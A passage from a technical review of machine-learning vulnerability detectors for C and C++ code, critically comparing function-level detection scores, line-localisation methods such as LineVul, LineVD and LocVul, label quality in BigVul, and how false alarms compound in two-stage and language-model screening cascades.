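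MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

A perfect detector scores 1 and random flagging scores about 0. The hypothetical detector from the first section, which found 16 of 20 vulnerable functions and raised 49 false alarms, would score 0.43.

PR-AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall across all thresholds, so it does not depend on any particular one. A random ranking scores about the same as the share of functions that are vulnerable. Le and Huynh did not publish their sample counts, but the word-based classifier's recall, false-positive rate and F1 imply that about 1.9% of the test functions were vulnerable. UniXcoder's 0.134 is therefore about seven times the score of a random ranking, and the word-based classifier's 0.089 is nearly five times that score.

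In the batch of 1,000 functions, UniXcoder would find about one of the 20 vulnerable ones and raise one false alarm. The word-based classifier would find 11 but raise 166 false alarms, so neither is a useful screen. The word-based classifier's higher F1 doesn't show that it is the better detector, because the two operate at very different thresholds. UniXcoder's higher PR-AUC suggests that it ranks functions better overall, but that its threshold was too strict for this to help. The fairest comparison would use UniXcoder's recall at the word-based classifier's 17% false-positive rate, which Le and Huynh do not report.

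A separate test on BigVul projects kept out of training supports this reading. ROC-AUC is the chance that a random vulnerable function scores higher than a random clean one, so a random ranking gets 0.5. UniXcoder's ROC-AUC was 0.90 and the word-based classifier's was 0.64, yet UniXcoder flagged only 0.2% of the vulnerable functions at its chosen threshold.

On pairs of vulnerable and patched functions, the trained detectors' accuracy was between 49.7% and 50.3%, about the same as guessing. This is limited evidence that they cannot tell the two versions apart, because a detector that calls both versions clean is also right half the time. If UniXcoder flagged only 4% of the vulnerable versions, its accuracy could not have been much above 52% even if it had never flagged a patched one. How often the vulnerable version got the higher score would have been a better test, but neither Le and Huynh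 nor Ding and colleagues report it.

In the CWE experiment, Le and Huynh tested whether a detector improves when it also learns to predict the type of weakness. They added a second head for this task and trained on the weighted sum of the two losses. In one version they shuffled the CWE labels, so that a function with an out-of-bounds write might be labeled as a memory leak. The detector did about as well with shuffled labels as with true ones. The difference in PR-AUC was 0.0002, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.008. So if the extra task helped at all, the meaning of the labels was probably not the reason. But the CWE head barely learned its task. In a related experiment, its F1 averaged over weakness types never exceeded about 10%, so correct labels had little chance to help. Le and Huynh also tried only one shuffling.

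Nobody can now recheck these detector results from the original records, because Le and Huynh no longer have the individual predictions, the run configurations, or the list showing which functions, commits and pairs went into the training and test sets. For other parts of the study, they lost the line rankings, the final prompt for the explanations, the instructions to the human raters and a log of memory use. They left out the sample sizes because an old record of them contradicts the published results. The figures for the word-based classifier are at least consistent with each other, since a prevalence of 1.9% also reproduces its MCC. But readers cannot check that the training and test data were kept separate, and errors in that separation have inflated many earlier scores.

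### Surface cues and the evidence for better transfer

These results fit the view that the classifiers mostly learn surface cues, features that often accompany vulnerable code without making it vulnerable. One cue is length, since the share of vulnerable functions in PrimeVul's training data is 34 times as high among the longest functions as among the shortest (*Mitigating fix reversal*, 2026). Another is vocabulary, since a simple classifier using only words can find half the vulnerable functions at three times the rate of random flagging. *SoK* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review of 149 papers, reports that detectors often fail after edits that don't change a program's behaviour, such as renaming variables.

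A reviewer with limited time might reasonably start with a surface cue such as function length, since long functions have more places for a mistake. But such a cue cannot show whether a fix worked, and it may stop being informative when the code comes from a different kind of author.

Better training data seems to help. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (2025), UniXcoder's accuracy on 230 pairs of C and C++ functions was 55% after training on BigVul, 71% after PrimeVul and 73% after TitanVul, a newer dataset. Length and vocabulary differ little within a pair, so 73% is hard to explain by those cues alone. The model may still have learned something fairly shallow, such as that patched functions contain more checks.

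Safdar and colleagues make a much stronger claim for VulGate, their collection of 236,663 functions. Nearly 90% of its training examples are "hard negatives", their term for vulnerable and clean functions that closely resemble each other. A version of UniXcoder with extra C and C++ pre-training and the longer 1,024-token limit reached an F1 of 89.1% on functions from PrimeVul. Safdar and colleagues call this a breakthrough, comparing it with the 21.4% that Ding and colleagues measured for UniXcoder.

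The two figures are not comparable, because half the functions in the VulGate team's test were vulnerable. The detector's precision and recall in that test imply a false-positive rate of about 14%. If only 2.7% of the functions were vulnerable, as in PrimeVul's own test set, the same detector would have a precision of 15% and an F1 of about 26%. It is also unclear where the team's test data came from, since it contains 7,422 vulnerable functions, more than the 6,968 in all of PrimeVul. The paper mentions no split by date. VulGate's labels may be less reliable too, because it lists 7,600 commits for more than 117,000 vulnerable functions. That is about 15 functions per commit, compared with about one in PrimeVul, though missing commit records in some of VulGate's source datasets could explain part of the difference.

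VulGate's best evidence is a smaller test on Linux code from 2024 and 2025, where only 78 of 1,883 functions were vulnerable. The detector found 64% of them, and 94% of the functions it flagged were vulnerable. Those rates would be good enough for a screen if they held up on a larger sample. However, Safdar and colleagues do not describe how they chose the clean functions, so it is unclear what the detector responded to. If the clean functions were mostly short, the detector could have distinguished some of them from the vulnerable ones by length alone.

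Reasoning models write out an analysis of the code before giving a verdict. Nie, Li and colleagues (2025), in *VulnLLM-R*, trained a model with seven billion weights on analyses written by two larger models, keeping only those that reached the right answer. When they trained the same base model to give verdicts without an analysis, it did worse, especially on CWE types missing from the training data. Both versions started from the same model, so the comparison is direct evidence that reasoning improves transfer.

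They also found that hard negatives were not enough on their own. When patched functions were the only clean examples, the model learned shortcuts, so they had to add ordinary functions. Training on PrimeVul as published also gave poor results, which they attribute to wrong labels and missing context.

Nie and colleagues report that the model also outperformed larger ones on Java, a language absent from its training data. But all the Java test programs came from the synthetic Juliet suite, and the training data included Juliet programs in C and C++, so the model may have recognised familiar templates. Its results on real projects are more convincing. With a tool that fetched related functions, it found 15 vulnerabilities in five widely used repositories. These were previously unknown, so it could not have memorised them from a public record. It is unclear from these results how many other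 vulnerabilities the model missed, and Nie and colleagues do not report how often it could tell a vulnerable function from its patched version.

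## How the second stage picks out lines

After the first stage flags a function, the second stage narrows it down to a short list of suspect lines. Mahyari trained a separate line classifier for this. Most later systems either add up the first stage's attention weights for each line, classify each statement together with related statements, or generate the text of the vulnerable lines. Published scores are a poor guide to which approach works best, because three studies of the same method on the same dataset reported that it ranked a vulnerable line in the top ten for 49%, 65% and 71% of functions.

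### Adding up attention

*LineVul* (Fu and Tantithamthavorn, 2022) describes the simplest approach. Its first stage is CodeBERT, fine-tuned to classify whole functions. The second stage reuses attention weights that CodeBERT has already calculated, so it needs no extra training or line-level labels.

In each layer, CodeBERT computes a query vector q and a key vector k for every token. The weight that token j gives to token i is

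a(j, i) = exp(q_j · k_i ÷ √d) ÷ Σ_m exp(q_j · k_m ÷ √d)

Here d is the length of the vectors, and m runs over all tokens in the function. CodeBERT does this in 12 parallel "heads" per layer. The weights that a token gives out always add up to 1, so tokens differ only in how much they receive. The score of a line is the total weight that its tokens receive:

line score = Σ a(j, i), over all tokens i in the line, all tokens j in the function and all heads

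LineVul then ranks the lines from highest score to lowest. Fu and Tantithamthavorn write that they combine the scores from all 12 layers, but *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models* (Pintore, Piras and colleagues, 2025) reports that LineVul uses only the first layer's. If so, the line scores are linked to the verdict rather indirectly, since the first layer's weights depend only on the tokens and their positions, and the verdict comes eleven layers later.

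The method assumes that the tokens that contributed most to the verdict are probably the vulnerable ones. Even if that is true, adding up token scores favours long lines. Suppose the `strcpy` line in `greet` has 8 tokens averaging 0.9, and the `printf` line has 12 tokens averaging 0.7. The harmless `printf` line scores 8.4 and ranks above the `strcpy` line, which scores 7.2.

### Measuring a ranked list

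Besides Top-k accuracy, Fu and Tantithamthavorn used two measures that later studies adopted. One is initial false alarms, the number of clean lines a reviewer reads before reaching the first vulnerable one. If a detector ranks the lines of `greet`, where line 3 is vulnerable, in the order 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, there is one initial false alarm. The function counts as a hit for Top-5 accuracy but not for Top-1, because line 3 ranks second.

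Effort at 20% recall is the share of all lines in the test set that a reviewer has to read to find 20% of the vulnerable ones. The reviewer starts with the functions most likely to be vulnerable and reads the highest-ranked lines first. Unlike the other two measures, this one also depends on how well the first stage ranks functions.

On BigVul, LineVul's Top-10 accuracy was 65%, with a median of one false alarm before the first vulnerable line. Five other ways of tracing the verdict back to tokens reached 52% to 58%, and the static analyser Cppcheck reached 15%. Finding 20% of the vulnerable lines with LineVul meant reading 0.75% of all lines, or 3,786 of 504,886. About 0.9% of BigVul's lines are vulnerable, so roughly one in four of the lines read would have been vulnerable.

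These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They come from the kind of BigVul test in which LineVul's first stage reached an F1 of 91%, and much of that performance disappears on cleaner data. The Top-10 figure also covers only the vulnerable functions that the first stage flagged. The first stage missed 14% of all vulnerable functions, and counting those as failures would lower Top-10 accuracy to about 56%.

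Some of the hits are also due to luck. Vulnerable functions in BigVul average about 95 lines, of which about four are vulnerable. In such a function, a random ordering has a 36% chance of putting a vulnerable line in the top ten. The chance is higher in shorter functions, and about one vulnerable function in six has fewer than ten lines. Fu and Tantithamthavorn did not compare LineVul with a random ordering, so it is hard to tell how much of the 65% reflects real localisation. The median of one initial false alarm is better evidence, because a random ordering of a 95-line function with four vulnerable lines would typically put about 14 clean lines before the first vulnerable one.

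### Classifying statements on a program graph

*LineVD* (Hin and Chen, 2022) trains its second stage directly on line labels. It represents a function as a program dependence graph, with each statement as a node. An edge connects two statements if one uses a value that the other sets, or if one determines whether the other runs. In `greet`, the `strcpy` call on line 3 depends on line 1 for the name and on line 2 for the buffer.

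CodeBERT turns each statement into a vector h_i and the whole function into another vector. A graph attention network then updates each statement's vector with information from its neighbours:

z_i = W × h_i

e_ij = LeakyReLU(a · [z_i, z_j])

α_ij = exp(e_ij) ÷ Σ_k exp(e_ik)

h_i′ = σ(Σ_j α_ij × z_j)

The network learns the weights W and a. LeakyReLU shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, and σ is a similar simple function. The sums run over statement i and its neighbours. The second line scores how relevant neighbour j is to statement i, the third converts these scores into weights that add up to 1, and the fourth combines the neighbours using those weights. After one round, the vector for the `strcpy` call includes information about the 24-byte reservation, no matter how many lines separate them. A second round adds information from the neighbours' neighbours.

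A classifier then assigns 0 or 1 to each statement and to the function as a whole. LineVD multiplies each statement's result by the function's, so it cannot flag a line in a function that it classifies as clean.

On BigVul, LineVD found 53% of the vulnerable statements, but its precision was only 27%, so almost three quarters of the statements it flagged were false alarms. Its F1 was 36%. Mahyari's line classifier had an F1 of 86% to 88%, but Mahyari tested it only on code already known to be vulnerable, whereas LineVD's test included clean functions.

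Hin and Chen also measured how much the function-level information contributes, which Mahyari did not. Without it, precision fell to 12%, recall to 25% and F1 to 15%. Multiplying by the function-level prediction can only remove flags, so dropping that step alone could not have lowered recall. Training on both tasks together probably improved the statement classifier too, although Hin and Chen also chose a new threshold for each version, which could also have affected recall. The graph mattered less, since F1 was still 30% without it. On projects absent from the training data, F1 was between 25% and 33%.

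### Generating the vulnerable lines

Kalouptsoglou, Siavvas and colleagues, in *LocVul*, treat localisation as a kind of summarisation. Their second stage is CodeT5, a language model with 223 million weights, which takes in a flagged function and generates the text of its vulnerable lines. They trained it on pairs of functions and vulnerable lines by minimising

L = −Σ_t ln p(y_t | y_1, …, y_(t−1), function)

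where y_t is the t-th token of the correct answer. The loss is low if the model gives each correct token a high probability, given the function and the tokens before it. This model is separate from the first stage, so it does not have to rely on whatever led the first stage to flag the function. Its output also suggests where a reviewer can stop reading, which a ranking of every line does not.

The drawback is that the generated text may not appear in the function. For `greet`, the model might produce `strcpy(buf, input);` although the variable is called `name`. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues therefore replace each such line with the most similar line in the source. They convert the generated line and each source line into vectors, g and s, and pick the source line with the highest cosine similarity:

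similarity = (g · s) ÷ (|g| × |s|)

The function's remaining lines follow in their original order.

Over ten runs on BigVul, LocVul's Top-10 accuracy averaged 82.8%, compared with 71.4% when the same team reran LineVul's attention method. The difference was larger at the top of the list, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.79 for LocVul and 0.44 for the attention method. This measure averages a score for each function, which is 1 if the first-ranked line is vulnerable, ½ if the first vulnerable line is second, and so on. LocVul generated exactly the labelled lines in about 60% of vulnerable functions. Its effort at 20% recall was only slightly better, at 0.57% compared with 0.61% for the attention method.

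Memorisation could explain part of this result. Kalouptsoglou and colleagues do not describe removing BigVul's duplicates, and a model that generates text can reproduce a line it learned from a copy. Exact copies affect only about 13% of vulnerable test functions, too few to account for the 60%, but near-copies may raise that share.

### Matching generated text to the source

Le and Huynh examined the matching step in their own pipeline, which also uses CodeT5. Even after they standardised the formatting, 90.8% of the generated statements did not exactly match any line of the function. They then compared several ways of turning the generated text into a ranking.

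| | Top-1 accuracy | Top-5 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 41.6% | 41.7% |
| Raw ranking | 83.1% | 83.3% |
| Closest line by spelling | 83.8% | 85.8% |
| Closest line by vector similarity | 82.2% | 84.9% |

Matching by spelling had a Top-1 accuracy 0.7 percentage points higher than the raw ranking, but the 95% interval runs from −0.8 to 2.3, so there may be no real advantage. It beat vector similarity by 1.6 points (0.2 to 2.9). Kalouptsoglou and colleagues found a clearer benefit from matching, which raised LocVul's Top-10 accuracy by 2.2 points. Their significance test implies that the improvement appeared in all ten runs.

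Le and Huynh report that 90.8% of generated statements are missing from the function, which is hard to reconcile with exact matching finding the right line 42% of the time. Perhaps they counted several candidate statements per function for the first figure, but counted each function once for the second, which is Top-1 accuracy. The "raw" ranking must also have involved some kind of matching, because text that is not in the function cannot be the correct line. Le and Huynh no longer have the line rankings or the exact code for the raw method, so these explanations are guesses.

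Matching guarantees that the reported line exists, which makes it easier for a reviewer to check. But if the model generated the wrong statement, matching does not make the line more likely to be vulnerable.

### Three sets of scores for one method

In *Improving vulnerability type prediction and line-level detection via adversarial training-based data augmentation*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also tested LineVul on BigVul as a baseline for their own system. Their scores for LineVul are much lower than those originally reported.

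| LineVul's attention method on BigVul | Top-10 accuracy | Initial false alarms | Effort at 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and Tantithamthavorn | 65% | 1 (median) | 0.75% |
| Rerun by Kalouptsoglou and colleagues | 71.4% | 2 (median) | 0.61% |
| Rerun by Chen and colleagues | 48.6% | 11.6 | 19.7% |

Kalouptsoglou and colleagues attribute their higher Top-10 accuracy mainly to leaving out functions with incomplete line labels. If a function has no labelled line, any ranking of its lines counts as a miss.

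Chen and colleagues do not explain why their scores are lower. For Top-10 accuracy, they may have counted functions that the first stage missed, which would account for a fall from 65% to about 56%. They also split the data differently, and they do not make clear whether they trained LineVul with its original settings or those of the new system. Researchers usually have less reason to tune a baseline than its inventors had.

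Their figure of 11.6 initial false alarms appears to be a mean, whereas the other two studies report medians. A few long functions with bad rankings can greatly raise a mean. In Hin and Chen's results for LineVD, for example, the first vulnerable statement ranked in the top five for 89% of functions, but a few very bad rankings raised its mean rank to 3.8.

The effort figure of 19.7% looks wrong, or at least differently calculated. Reading lines in random order would also find 20% of the vulnerable ones after about 20% of the lines, so 19.7% would mean the ranking was nearly useless. Yet Chen and colleagues report that reading the top 20% of lines finds 34% of the vulnerable ones. The two figures could hardly both be true of a single ranking of the whole test set. They may calculate effort separately for each function, in which case the formula fails for functions with fewer than five vulnerable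 lines, because 20% of four or fewer lines rounds down to zero.

The differences in the table come at least partly from how each team counted, so they do not show that LineVul's performance declined. Comparisons within one study are safer, though they still depend on a fair baseline.

Chen and colleagues' system had a Top-10 accuracy of 73% to 81%, depending on the underlying model. It learns to predict the CWE type and the vulnerable lines together, and during training it slightly alters the vectors for variable and function names so that the model relies less on those names. Without these alterations, joint training raised CodeBERT's Top-10 accuracy from 37% to 62%. However, they describe the single-task version as trained only to predict the type. If that is also true of the version in the line-level test, the improvement may simply come from training on line labels. They also did not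 repeat the experiment with shuffled CWE labels, the check that undermined a similar claim in Le and Huynh's study.

### Does the verdict depend on the vulnerable lines?

LineVul's approach works only if the vulnerable lines influence the first stage's verdict. Pintore and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with a measure they call Detection Alignment. Each line gets a relevance r between 0 and 1, according to how much it influenced the verdict. It also gets a label g, which is 1 if the line is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. For each function,

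Detection Alignment = Σ min(r, g) ÷ Σ max(r, g)

where both sums run over all lines. The score is 1 if every vulnerable line has a relevance of 1 and every other line has 0. A vulnerable function that the detector fails to flag scores 0.

Pintore and colleagues trained three models on each of three datasets and tested all of them on BigVul. They calculated relevance from attention in the first layer, from attention in the last layer, and with two methods that trace the verdict back through the network. The table gives the range across these four calculations. It omits LineVul trained on PrimeVul, which had an F1 below 0.01.

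| Training data | Model | F1 for functions | Detection Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | CodeBERT | 0.40 | 0.094 to 0.124 |
| BigVul | LineVul | 0.91 | 0.085 to 0.121 |
| BigVul | CodeT5-Small | 0.93 | 0.078 to 0.122 |
| Devign | CodeBERT | 0.13 | 0.101 to 0.118 |
| Devign | LineVul | 0.11 | 0.091 to 0.128 |
| Devign | CodeT5-Small | 0.10 | 0.092 to 0.138 |
| PrimeVul | CodeBERT | 0.17 | about 0 |
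| PrimeVul | CodeT5-Small | 0.29 | 0.005 to 0.011 |

Even the two detectors with an F1 above 0.9 had alignment scores of only 0.08 to 0.12. Pintore and colleagues conclude that the verdicts depend mostly on non-vulnerable lines.

The low scores do not prove that the detectors rank lines badly, however, because even a perfect ranking can have low alignment. Suppose a function has one vulnerable line with a relevance of 1.0 and twenty other lines with 0.3 each. The vulnerable line ranks first, but the alignment is only 1 / (1 + 20 × 0.3) = 1/7, or about 0.14. Long functions lower the score further. If a 95-line function has one vulnerable line with a relevance of 1.0 and every other line has just 0.1, the alignment is about 0.10.

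The scores are also not evidence that the detectors locate vulnerable lines well. A method that gave every line a relevance of 1 would have an alignment equal to the share of lines that are vulnerable. The median share in BigVul's vulnerable functions is 7%, and in a quarter of them it is 20% or more. The measured values may therefore be little better than this uninformative baseline, which Pintore and colleagues did not report.

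The measure also mixes localisation with detection. The models trained on PrimeVul probably scored near zero because they flagged few of the vulnerable functions, and each missed function counts as 0. False alarms have no effect, because the average covers only vulnerable functions. Almost half of Devign's functions are labelled vulnerable, so models trained on it may flag a large share of all functions. This would explain how detectors with an F1 of about 0.1 aligned as well as one with 0.93. Of the 1,055 vulnerable functions, 426 exceeded the token limit, so the models received only the beginning of each. A vulnerable line in the missing part could not have any relevance.

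One test function, much like `greet`, copies a name with `strcpy` without checking its length. CodeBERT trained on Devign correctly flagged the function as vulnerable, but gave the `strcpy` line a relevance of only about 0.35. Pointer arithmetic and a later call to `memcpy`, another copying function, scored higher, so a reviewer who followed the ranking would start with the wrong lines. Pintore and colleagues point out that `memcpy` occurs 766 times in Devign's vulnerable functions, whereas `strcpy` appears in only 36 of them. The model may have learned to associate `memcpy` with vulnerabilities in general, and so flagged the function for a poor reason.

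### What a predicted line adds to an explanation

A reviewer usually needs to know why a line is dangerous as well as where it is. In the last stage of Le and Huynh's pipeline, a small language model with 1.5 billion parameters explains the fault and suggests a repair. They tested it on 50 vulnerable functions, five from each of ten families of weakness. The model explained every function under four conditions that gave it different amounts of information. Two people rated the explanations without being told the condition, although the text often revealed it. The table shows the average ratings, on a scale of 1 to 5, and the share of explanations that contained an unsupported claim.

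| Information given to the model | Root cause | Evidence | CWE type | Repair | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function only | 1.40 | 2.27 | 1.40 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function and predicted line | 1.34 | 3.42 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 90% |
| Function, predicted line and predicted type | 1.40 | 3.51 | 1.40 | 1.27 | 86% |
| Function, true line and true type | 1.86 | 4.43 | 3.70 | 1.59 | 87% |

The predicted line made the explanations better supported by the code, raising the evidence rating from 2.27 to 3.42. It did not help the model identify the root cause or suggest a useful repair. Adding the predicted type made no clear difference to any rating. The true line and type improved the evidence and type ratings further, but the increase in the root-cause rating, from 1.34 to 1.86, was not statistically significant after Le and Huynh corrected for 15 comparisons.

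So this model could not explain the fault even when it was given the correct line. Language models of this size are weak by current standards, and a stronger one might make better use of the line or find it without help. The individual ratings are public, unlike the records behind the localisation results, so other researchers can recheck this analysis.

The sample probably favoured the pipeline, because Le and Huynh included only functions for which every stage had produced an output. All 50 functions were also vulnerable, so the experiment did not test what happens when the first stage wrongly flags a clean function and the second stage passes on one of its lines. The explanation might expose the mistake or make the false alarm more convincing.

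### Labels that mark the repair

All of these localisation scores depend on labels that researchers took from the lines a fix changed. These lines show where a programmer repaired the fault, which may not be where the fault lies. A programmer could repair `greet` in several ways:

- Enlarging the buffer deletes the old line 2, so line 2 gets the label.
- Replacing `strcpy` with a bounded copy deletes line 3, so line 3 gets the label.
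- Adding a length check before line 3 deletes nothing, so no line gets a label.
- Trimming the name in the calling function changes no line of `greet` at all.

The fault is the same in all four cases, but a localiser that picks line 3 would be wrong in the first, right in the second, and impossible to score in the other two.

Hin and Chen label the deleted lines and, to cover fixes that only add code, every line connected to an added line by a data or control dependency. If the added check makes `greet` return early when the name is too long, lines 3 and 4 run only when the check passes. Both lines therefore get the label, although the `printf` on line 4 is harmless.

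The rule can also add labels when the fix changes just one line. CVE-2018-12896 is an integer overflow in the Linux kernel, and its fix edited one line of the function that Hin and Chen use as an example. Their rule labels three more lines, which supply values to the edited line or determine whether it runs. The function has about 30 lines, so a random ordering would have about a 16% chance of putting a labelled line in the top five if only one were labelled, and about a 50% chance with four. This may help explain why LineVD's Top-5 accuracy was 90% in Hin and Chen's test and 24% when Chen and colleagues reran it with BigVul's line labels.

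LineVD's results by statement type suggest that it may have learned some of the labelling rule itself. Its F1 was 68% for function declarations, the opening lines that give a function's name and inputs, but only 33% for assignments. A declaration is rarely the cause of a vulnerability, but the rule can label it vulnerable whenever an added line uses one of the function's inputs. The test set contained 656 declarations labelled vulnerable and, judging by BigVul's usual proportion, roughly 1,100 vulnerable functions. If that estimate is right, a program that always picked the first line would find a line labelled vulnerable in about 60% of vulnerable functions.

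Errors in the function labels make the problem worse. Roughly three quarters of BigVul's "vulnerable" functions are mislabelled, and their "vulnerable" lines are just lines that a programmer changed in the same commit as a security fix. The localisation scores for LineVul, LineVD and LocVul all come from BigVul, so a high score may mostly show that a detector can predict which lines a security commit will change. Such predictions could still help a reviewer decide where to edit a function that really is vulnerable, but they are weak evidence that the detector has found the cause.

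## How false alarms pass through the two stages

A false alarm begins when the first stage flags a clean function. If the second stage always returns a line, it directs the reviewer to a specific line that isn't vulnerable. A second stage that can return "none" may stop the false alarm. Even so, the number of false alarms depends mostly on the first stage, because clean functions greatly outnumber vulnerable ones.

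### Why most flags are wrong when vulnerabilities are rare

Suppose a screen checks N functions. Write π for prevalence, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. The batch contains N × π vulnerable functions, of which the first stage flags N × π × r. It also flags N × (1 − π) × f clean ones. Dividing the hits by all flags cancels N and gives the precision formula from the first section. Dividing hits by false alarms gives a version that is easier to work with:

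hits ÷ false alarms = (r ÷ f) × (π ÷ (1 − π))

The ratio r ÷ f, called the likelihood ratio, depends on the detector. The other factor depends only on prevalence and equals 1/49 when 2% of functions are vulnerable, so a detector has to flag vulnerable functions at 49 times the rate of clean ones for half of its flags to be right. Even with perfect recall, that requires a false-positive rate no higher than about 2%.

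The table applies this to 10,000 functions, 200 of them vulnerable, using three detectors from Le and Huynh's study. The middle detector is a version of UniXcoder that they trained with hard-example mining, which concentrates training on examples that are difficult for the model.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | r ÷ f | Hits | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 53.3% | 16.96% | 3 | 107 | 1,662 | 6% |
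| UniXcoder with hard-example mining | 13.0% | 1.31% | 10 | 26 | 128 | 17% |
| UniXcoder with true CWE labels | 4.7% | 0.11% | 43 | 9 | 11 | 47% |

With the word-based classifier, a reviewer has to open about 17 flagged functions for each real vulnerability found. The strictest detector reduces this to about two, but it misses 191 of the 200 vulnerable functions. Hard-example mining falls between the two, though its recall varied widely across the five training runs, with a standard deviation of eight percentage points.

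Stefan Axelsson made the same point about network intrusion detection in 2000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) argues that people in the field still have no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

Some researchers would accept many more false alarms. *RealVuln* (2026) argues that a tool with 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate protects more code than one with 25% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, because an attacker needs only one missed flaw. In the batch of 10,000, the first tool would find 180 vulnerable functions and raise 2,940 false alarms, while the second would find 50 and raise 490. Each additional vulnerable function found therefore comes with about 19 more false alarms. The stricter tool has the higher F1 score (14% against 11%), but *RealVuln* prefers F3, which weights recall nine times as heavily as precision and gives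 the more sensitive tool the higher score (37% against 21%).

That preference is reasonable if reviewers check all 3,120 flags. *RealVuln* notes that developers stop trusting tools with too many false positives, but treats this as a usability problem rather than a security problem. That distinction is doubtful for a screen, because a flag can't improve security if nobody reads it.

### The chain rule for a vulnerable function

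For a vulnerable function, the screen succeeds only if the first stage flags it and the second stage then picks a right line. The probability is

P(flagged and right line) = P(flagged) × P(right line, given flagged)

Le and Huynh add a third factor for their pipeline, the probability that the explanation is good given that the pipeline flagged the code and identified the right line. Each factor is conditional on the earlier successes, so the rule does not assume that the stages make independent errors.

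In Le and Huynh's separate localisation test, the best method ranked a vulnerable line first for 83.8% of functions. If that rate held for every flagged function, the word-based classifier's 107 hits would lead to about 89 correctly located vulnerabilities, or 45% of the 200, and the strictest detector's nine hits to about eight, or 4%. These estimates are only illustrations. Le and Huynh did not multiply their own scores, because they had tested the stages on different data, and the functions that pass a strict first stage may be easier or harder to localise than average.

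The two stages together cannot locate a larger share of vulnerabilities than the first stage detects. Improving the localiser from 83.8% to 100% would locate about 18 more vulnerabilities with the word-based classifier, but fewer than two more with the strictest detector.

### How many false line alarms the gate removes

Mahyari did not measure how many false line alarms the gate removes, but a rough estimate can use a line false-alarm rate of 0.8%, the most plausible reading of the published error rates. Suppose a batch contains 9,800 clean files of 100 lines each, or 980,000 lines.

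| | Clean files that reach the second stage | Clean lines flagged |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 9,800 | 7,840 |
| Gate that wrongly passes 17% | 1,666 | about 1,333 |
| Gate that wrongly passes 1% | 98 | about 78 |

The gate lets through a share of false line alarms equal to its false-positive rate, so a gate with a 1% rate removes 99% of them. But a gate this strict may also remove most of the real vulnerabilities. In Le and Huynh's results, the detector with a false-positive rate near 1% found only 13% of the vulnerable functions.

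The calculation assumes that the line classifier has the same error rate in every clean file as in Mahyari's vulnerable code, but the rate may well be higher in files that the first stage wrongly passes. If the classifier flags 4% of lines in those 1,666 files and about 0.14% in the rest, the average is still 0.8%, and the system without a gate still flags 7,840 lines. But about 6,660 of those lines are in files that pass the gate, so the gate removes only 15% of the false alarms instead of 83%.

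### Second stages that can answer "none"

LineVul ranks the lines of every function it receives, and LocVul matches its generated text to the closest real line, so both return a suspect line even for a clean function. If either ran after the word-based classifier, the 1,662 clean functions would all reach the reviewer with a suspect line attached.

If the second stage marks five lines in each 35-line function, the reviewer would still have less to read, about 8,800 lines instead of 61,900. But 94% of the flagged functions would still be clean, and rejecting a false alarm can take more than five lines of reading. If the second stage points to a `strcpy` call that is safe because of an earlier length check, the reviewer has to find that check.

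A classifier that judges each line separately, like Mahyari's, can clear a function by flagging none of its lines. If it wrongly flags 0.8% of clean lines and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags nothing in a clean 100-line file is 0.992¹⁰⁰, or about 45%. It would therefore clear about 750 of the 1,666 clean files that pass the 17% gate, and the other 920 would reach the reviewer with at least one flagged line.

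*Agentic Security* (2026) gives the general rule for a second stage that accepts or rejects each flag. If the stages err independently, their recalls multiply to give the recall of the cascade, and so do their false-positive rates. In the paper's example, the first stage has 90% recall and a 30% false-positive rate, the second has 85% and 10%, and 5% of items are vulnerable. Adding the second stage raises precision from 14% to 57%. Recall falls from 90% to about 77%, because the second stage also rejects some real vulnerabilities.

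If the same second stage were applied to the word-based classifier's flags, it would keep about 91 of the 107 hits and 166 of the 1,662 false alarms, raising precision from 6% to 35%. This estimate assumes that the two stages make errors independently, which is often wrong. *Agentic Security* points out that two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs. If the second stage accepted half of the false alarms instead of a tenth, precision would reach only about 10%.

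The second stage can reject more real vulnerabilities than false alarms. In a web security experiment, *Case-Level Verification in Scanner–LLM Cascades*, Sun, Yao and colleagues (2026) used a scanner that sends attack requests to a running web application, then had a language model accept or reject each of its 91 findings. The cascade removed 47.6% of the false alarms and detected 62.1% of the 87 vulnerable cases. These percentages imply that 70 of the scanner's findings were correct and 21 were false. The language model would have rejected 10 false alarms but also 16 real vulnerabilities, raising precision only from 77% to 83%. Scanning a live application differs from reading source code, but a code screen could face the same trade-off.

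Sun and colleagues also found that the model should judge findings separately. When it gave one verdict for each group of related findings, it removed 42.9% of the false positives in the best result, but recall was only 51.7%. Rejecting a group discards any real vulnerability in it. A file-level screen has the same problem if its second stage can only reject whole files.

*Vulnerability Localization Benchmark* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents decide when to report nothing. Each agent had to search a repository for a given type of weakness and either name the files that contained it or answer that there was none. For each of 500 real vulnerabilities, the test used one copy of the repository from just before the fix and one from just after. The table shows, for six of the 27 models, how often the agent named no file, either because it answered "none"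 or because it stopped without an answer.

| | No file named before the fix | No file named after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Antares-3B | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16% | 19% to 28% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 33% |
| GLM-5.2 | 29% | 58% |
| CodeScout-14B | 59% | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 70% | 75% |

A good screen would answer "none" for a low percentage of repositories before the fix and a high percentage after it. Only GLM-5.2 shows a large difference. GPT-5.5 and Antares-3B, a small model trained for this task, were the best at locating the right files, but they also named files in most repositories after the fix. A high rate of "none" after the fix is not enough either, because Granite-4.0-1B named no file in any fixed repository but also never found a vulnerable file.

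Some of the apparent false alarms may be real vulnerabilities, because a fixed repository can contain others of the same type. Searching a whole repository is also harder than judging one flagged function, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that a second stage that can answer "none" will not necessarily do so when it should.

### Setting a threshold for a fixed budget

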